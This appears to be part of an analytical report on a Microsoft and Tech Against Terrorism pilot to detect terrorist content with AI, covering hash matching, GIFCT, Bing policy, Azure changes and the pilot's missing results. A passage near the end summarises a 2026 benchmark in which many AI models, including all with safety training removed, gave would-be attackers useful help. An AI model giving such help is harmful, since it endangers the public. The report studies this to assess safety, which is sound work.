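The only detection methods the report describes for terrorist content are hash matching and the review of reports from users and others. Microsoft's EU report for 2023 also mentioned "other forms of proactive detection", without naming them. If hash matching accounted for nearly all the automated finds in 2025, nearly everything Microsoft acted on was a copy of known material, and its own services had the same gap that the pilot was supposed to close for others.

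Microsoft names GIFCT and the Christchurch Call as partners in this work, but not Tech Against Terrorism. It says it takes hashes from GIFCT's database when GIFCT activates its procedure for attackers' footage. Hashes with incident labels make up about 13 percent of the database. Microsoft does not make clear whether it still searches for matches to the rest, as it did for other companies' videos in 2017.

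Microsoft reinstated 6.67 percent of the accounts it acted on for such content on appeal. Microsoft doesn't give the number of accounts, so this could mean one out of 15 or 100 out of 1,500. The rate was higher for accounts linked to child exploitation material, at 15.08 percent. However, people in the two groups may appeal at different rates, and neither figure is an error rate.

The EU report for 2023 doesn't provide a usable comparison, because its figures cover one region and count complaints about content, whereas the 2025 figures are global and count items and reinstated accounts. In 2023, Microsoft received 21 complaints from people in the EU who wanted content restored, and restored none of it. Skype's retirement in May 2025 would complicate even a comparison of global totals.

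Bing has a much narrower rule, essentially unchanged since 2016. Microsoft removes links to terrorist content only when local law requires search providers to do so. It reasoned that Bing generally doesn't host content, and that societies, acting through their governments, should decide what a tool for finding information may show. In 2016 it was already removing links in France, where the police routinely supplied lists. Where the law doesn't require removal, a terrorist group's website can stay in Bing's results even though Microsoft would delete the same material from OneDrive. This matters for the roughly 400 websites that Hadley wanted the debate to focus on.

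The rule reflects a judgement about speech, since Microsoft can remove content from Bing's search index. It scans the index for child abuse images and blocks sites that contain them. It also removes reported intimate images from Bing's results worldwide if the person shown did not consent. Terrorist content is harder to define, and a researcher or journalist may have good reason to look for it. In 2017 Microsoft tried another approach, working with ISD to show advertisements for counter-extremist videos when people searched for certain terms. It reported a better-than-average click-through rate, which does not measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

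### Cooperation without penalties

The case for voluntary commitments is that they have produced work no law required. Microsoft received no removal orders in 2023 under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, so it made any removals in the EU that year without one. GIFCT grew from four members to 39 by the end of 2025, and three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with its membership programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told GZERO Media that companies now have people on call around the clock to stop broadcasts of attacks. He called the effect transformative, though he was speaking for one of the companies involved.

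Axios credits the crisis protocol with helping to achieve a "comprehensive takedown" of the Buffalo shooting livestream. But NE Global's *Countering online extremism online* cites research that found the video on Telegram and AnonFiles, and says it also spread on Facebook, Twitter, Vimeo, BitChute and Streamable. Both accounts can be partly right, since a protocol can speed up removal at member companies and still leave copies elsewhere. Vimeo and Streamable joined GIFCT two years after the shooting.

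Companies can also leave GIFCT, as X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, did in 2025 to concentrate on its internal safety work. Google missed the Christchurch Call's Paris summit, but it and Microsoft were the only companies in the Call's progress report at the time. Axios noted that the Call's supporters had "virtually no reporting requirements" and could cut moderation while taking credit for signing.

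Even when organisations report, the numbers can be hard to interpret. GIFCT's report for 2024 gives the number of times it activated its incident procedures as seven in one place and four in another, and its next report lists five for that year. The figures may count different kinds of activation, but GIFCT doesn't reconcile them.

The EU regulation requires Microsoft to publish certain figures, even when they are zero, but no such duty applied to the pilot. Neither the Call nor the nine steps gave anyone the power to demand the briefing the partners had planned, or to penalise them if it didn't appear. That freedom has some value, because companies might attempt fewer uncertain projects if failure carried a penalty. But a duty to publish the findings, including disappointing ones, would burden companies much less than a penalty for failure, and would let smaller platforms and other developers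 learn from a failed test.

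## What has been reported since the announcement

The six months the partners had set themselves ended in May 2024. No briefing from around that date has been found, nor has an accuracy figure, a launch or a statement that the work was over. The public evidence consists of a few remarks by Tech Against Terrorism and some changes to Microsoft's product, and most of it is ambiguous.

### The missing briefing

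Tech Against Terrorism posted ten items on its news page between its review of 2023 and its statement on the Southport riots in the summer of 2024. They include a new PhD studentship, an honour for Hadley and responses to the Moscow concert hall attack. None of the headlines is about Microsoft. Since the organisation posted news of a studentship, it would probably also have posted any good news about its project with Microsoft.

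The partners may still have given the briefing, possibly in a private talk. Tech Against Terrorism had said that they would "report back on our progress in six months", without saying to whom. In *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*, Hadley (2024) lists two events that would have suited a briefing, a webinar on the challenges and opportunities of generative AI for counter-terrorism and an appearance at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety. He does not mention the pilot in connection with either. An account could also be in the papers of the Christchurch Call or in Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Reports.

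### From "piloting" to "previous partnerships"

The first report of progress is from December 2023, when Hadley (2023) wrote in *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2023* that with Microsoft "we are piloting an AI-powered tool", so the work had apparently begun. He also reported that the TCAP had started to cover unofficial media outlets that support terrorist groups, and instructional material linked to attacks. Most of the archive consisted of official releases, so this addition could have given the pilot some of the supporter-made material that a classifier would otherwise lack. Hadley did not say how much of this material there was.

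A few weeks later, Tech Against Terrorism set out its agenda for the year in *Facing the Online Terrorist Threat in 2024* (2024). It hoped that its partnerships with Microsoft and with Google's Jigsaw unit would "come to fruition this year" and make tools available to platforms. The document did not mention the briefing.

The next remark came at about the time the briefing was due, in an undated Tech Against Terrorism post welcoming OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models. The post appears in the news list between items on Britain's ban on the neo-Nazi network Terrorgram in April 2024 and the King's Birthday Honours in June. In it, Hadley praised generative AI as an investigative and analytical tool and said his organisation had sought to use its potential "through previous partnerships with Microsoft and Azure".

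"Previous" suggests that the work was over, though the word can also describe something that began earlier and is still going on. The phrase is imprecise, since Azure belongs to Microsoft, and one adjective in a press quote is weak evidence. The rest of the post is at least as informative. In it, Tech Against Terrorism recommended using generative AI to detect the scale of the terrorist threat. That recommendation was an obvious place to mention a working detector if the pilot had produced one by then.

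By December 2024 the organisation had developed its own large language model, which Hadley reported "successfully identifies and classifies terrorist content for alerting through the TCAP". This is very close to the first job the partners had planned for the pilot's tool. Hadley credited the support of Public Safety Canada, the government department that also funded the TCAP. He credited Google Jigsaw for another tool but did not mention Microsoft in the review.

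A team of five to ten people probably adapted an existing large language model, or wrote instructions for one, rather than training one from scratch. The model could have run on Microsoft's cloud, and the team could have used lessons from the pilot, but no source reports either. Hadley gave no figures to support "successfully", so the public knows as little about this tool's accuracy as about the pilot's.

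In 2024, the TCAP mostly offered platforms more of the older method, hash matching. Tech Against Terrorism introduced a service that let platforms import hashes in bulk from a collection of over 182,000. The service does not help them detect new files, which the pilot was mainly meant to do.

In a long interview in July 2025, CTC Sentinel asked Hadley directly about his organisation's core tools. He described software that uses language models to check whether a platform has removed an item, summarise terrorist activity and draft intelligence assessments. He did not mention Microsoft, but this is weak evidence about the project because he did not mention Jigsaw either, and he had certainly built a tool with Jigsaw. The December 2024 review is better evidence that the Microsoft project had stopped producing anything he wished to advertise, because he listed joint work there and left the project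 out.

He also told the interviewer that AI systems able to sort content on a very large scale were "probably a few years away". He had in mind teams of AI agents that would look for threats to life and signs of radicalisation, which is harder than flagging propaganda. He did not present the pilot as a step towards them.

### Changes to Azure AI Content Safety

Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, a change log for the service, lists what the company added in the months after the announcement. In January 2024 it released finished versions of the code libraries that developers use to connect to the service. In March it previewed Prompt Shields, which looks for attempts to trick a language model, and a feature that checks whether a model's answer agrees with sources supplied by a user. Together with the November 2023 additions, these changes mainly served companies building chatbots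 and would have done very little to help a file host find terrorist videos among its uploads.

As of July 2024, the log had no entry on terrorism or the pilot. Microsoft uses it to record new features, enhancements and documentation updates, so a new terrorism category would have belonged there, though an improvement to the models behind the existing categories might not have.

In May 2024 Microsoft introduced a feature closer to the pilot's purpose, "custom categories (rapid)", which lets a customer define a new pattern of harmful content and scan text and images for matches. Microsoft did not connect it with the pilot, and presented it as a general feature, equally useful against a new scam or slur. But the briefing was due that same month, and Tech Against Terrorism could have used such a feature to describe a new propaganda series within hours. Customers also have to supply the expertise.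 A platform with no moderators can't easily define terrorist propaganda or gather verified examples of it, which is why the partners had wanted to start from the TCAP.

Microsoft's documentation listed terrorist material under violence by September 2024, but it is unclear when Microsoft added this. The listing may predate the pilot, or it may be a later edit that nobody logged. Without a version from before November 2023 to compare, there are no grounds for crediting the listing to Tech Against Terrorism's data.

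In its EU report on terrorist content for 2023, Microsoft (2024) named the EU Internet Forum, GIFCT and the Christchurch Call as partners, but not Tech Against Terrorism. The pilot was only seven weeks old when the reporting year ended, and it was meant for other companies' platforms, while the report covers Microsoft's own services. Microsoft's figures for 2025 don't mention Tech Against Terrorism either, perhaps for the second reason.

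### Altitude and Videntifier

The project with Jigsaw had a clearer outcome. It produced Altitude, a web application that helps moderators at small and medium-sized platforms filter and group suspect items, deal with several at once, and see which terrorist group an item may relate to and what policy applies. TechRadar's *Google is using Jigsaw to track terrorism* reported its release as a free tool.

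Google handed Altitude over to Tech Against Terrorism around July 2024. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Altitude, an open-source tool built with Google Jigsaw*, the non-profit took charge of maintenance and development while Jigsaw stayed on as an adviser. Altitude is free and open source, but platforms have to request it or get it through the bronze tier of the organisation's membership network. Tech Against Terrorism said that it had tested Altitude with small and medium-sized platforms over the previous year and had helped them, but it named no platforms and gave no measurements, so there is no public evidence of how well the tool works.

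Two months after the briefing was due, Tech Against Terrorism listed better detection algorithms among the planned improvements. It did not mention a classifier from the Microsoft pilot, although one would have fitted well there.

The two projects differ partly because of what each partner could give away. Altitude mainly organises information for a human moderator, so it can be useful without reaching any particular accuracy. Google had made it open source, so Tech Against Terrorism could keep it going without Google's engineers. Azure AI Content Safety is a paid service that runs on Microsoft's computers, so if Microsoft stopped working on the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism would have no program to take over, unless the partners had privately agreed otherwise.

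Tech Against Terrorism also announced a "strategic partnership" with Videntifier, a company whose software recognises known images and videos, to improve the detection of illegal content and the response to it. The announcement is not among the organisation's headlines from October 2023 to August 2024, so it came either before or after that period. No joint product or test result has come to light. The Microsoft partnership is therefore not the only one without a visible follow-up, and the lack of news about its pilot does not suggest an unusual failure.

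### The 2026 tests of AI models

Tech Against Terrorism's best-known AI work since the pilot addresses a different problem, whether AI models help people who are planning attacks. It published a benchmark measuring this on 1 July 2026. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the organisation put almost 2,500 single questions, all in English, to 27 models. About a third of the answers gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. The questions covered 26 of the 151 ways of misusing AI it had identified.

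By October it had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Such a strict test is reasonable because one such answer could do great harm, but it makes the failure rate depend on how many questions the testers ask. A model that answers, on average, one in 200 mass-casualty questions would probably fail if asked 200 of them.

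The overall failure rate also depends on which models were tested. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that every model whose safety training had been deliberately removed failed. Including more of these models would raise the overall rate. The figure of three in five describes this collection of models and is weak evidence about the ones most people use.

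Neither the July release nor Kitson's article mentions any role for Microsoft. Tech Against Terrorism described the benchmark as "built independently and self-funded". The tests don't measure how well a model detects propaganda, so they can't replace the pilot's evaluation. They do show that the organisation can run a large evaluation and is willing to publish results that embarrass technology companies. In the pilot, however, it was testing a partner's commercial product and may not have been free to publish on its own.

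### Why the results may be missing

The simplest explanation is that the pilot ended without a usable tool. The partners had said they would offer it to smaller platforms if the pilot succeeded, and no offer followed. Hadley's phrase "previous partnerships" is consistent with this, as is a review that credits Google but does not mention Microsoft. The strongest evidence is that Tech Against Terrorism had built a language model for the TCAP by the end of 2024, which it would have needed less if it had a working tool from Microsoft.

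A pilot can end this way even if the technology did not fail its tests. The tool may have worked but cost too much to run, or the partners may have turned to other work. Hadley complained to CTC Sentinel that governments and technology companies had "comprehensively defunded" counter-terrorism, and that few businesses were prepared to pay to solve social problems they had helped create. He did not name Microsoft, which remained involved in the field as chair of GIFCT's board in 2024. General-purpose language models were also getting better and cheaper over this period. If a handful of people could use one to classify terrorist content by December 2024, a specially tuned Azure service may have seemed unnecessary before it was finished.

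Microsoft may instead have absorbed the results into Azure AI Content Safety without announcing it. The published terms allowed this, since they provided for using the TCAP to "assess and enhance" the service. Engineers could have retrained the violence models on TCAP items, and customers would have noticed only that some scores had changed. An outsider would need scores for the same terrorist items from before and after the pilot to detect such a change, and nobody has published any.

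Several things count against the idea that Microsoft quietly improved its product through the partnership. A year after the announcement, Microsoft still offered neither video analysis nor official support for Arabic, so the product can't have included everything the partners had described. A company would also normally want its customers to know that a UN-backed charity had helped improve a paid product. And quiet improvement could explain only Microsoft's part of the partnership. The partners had also talked of giving smaller platforms access through the TCAP, which they could hardly have done on any scale without telling the platforms.

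The remaining possibility is that the partners have results and are keeping them private. Publishing a table of misses by group, language and format would show propagandists which material gets through. Microsoft might not want to publish a high error rate for something it sells, and Tech Against Terrorism might not want to embarrass a founding funder. The promised "briefing" had no stated audience, so it could also be private.

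Security is a better reason for withholding the details than for withholding all the results. An overall detection rate and false positive rate would give propagandists little help, and the Home Office published both for its classifier in 2018. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism revealed which kinds of attack-related request AI models refuse least often, which a would-be attacker could use more directly. Commercial caution is a more plausible reason, though there is no direct evidence for it. Even if the partners did withhold their results, that would not explain why no tool appeared, because Microsoft could have released one without publishing its error rates. The most likely explanation is still that the pilot ended without a tool fit to offer.
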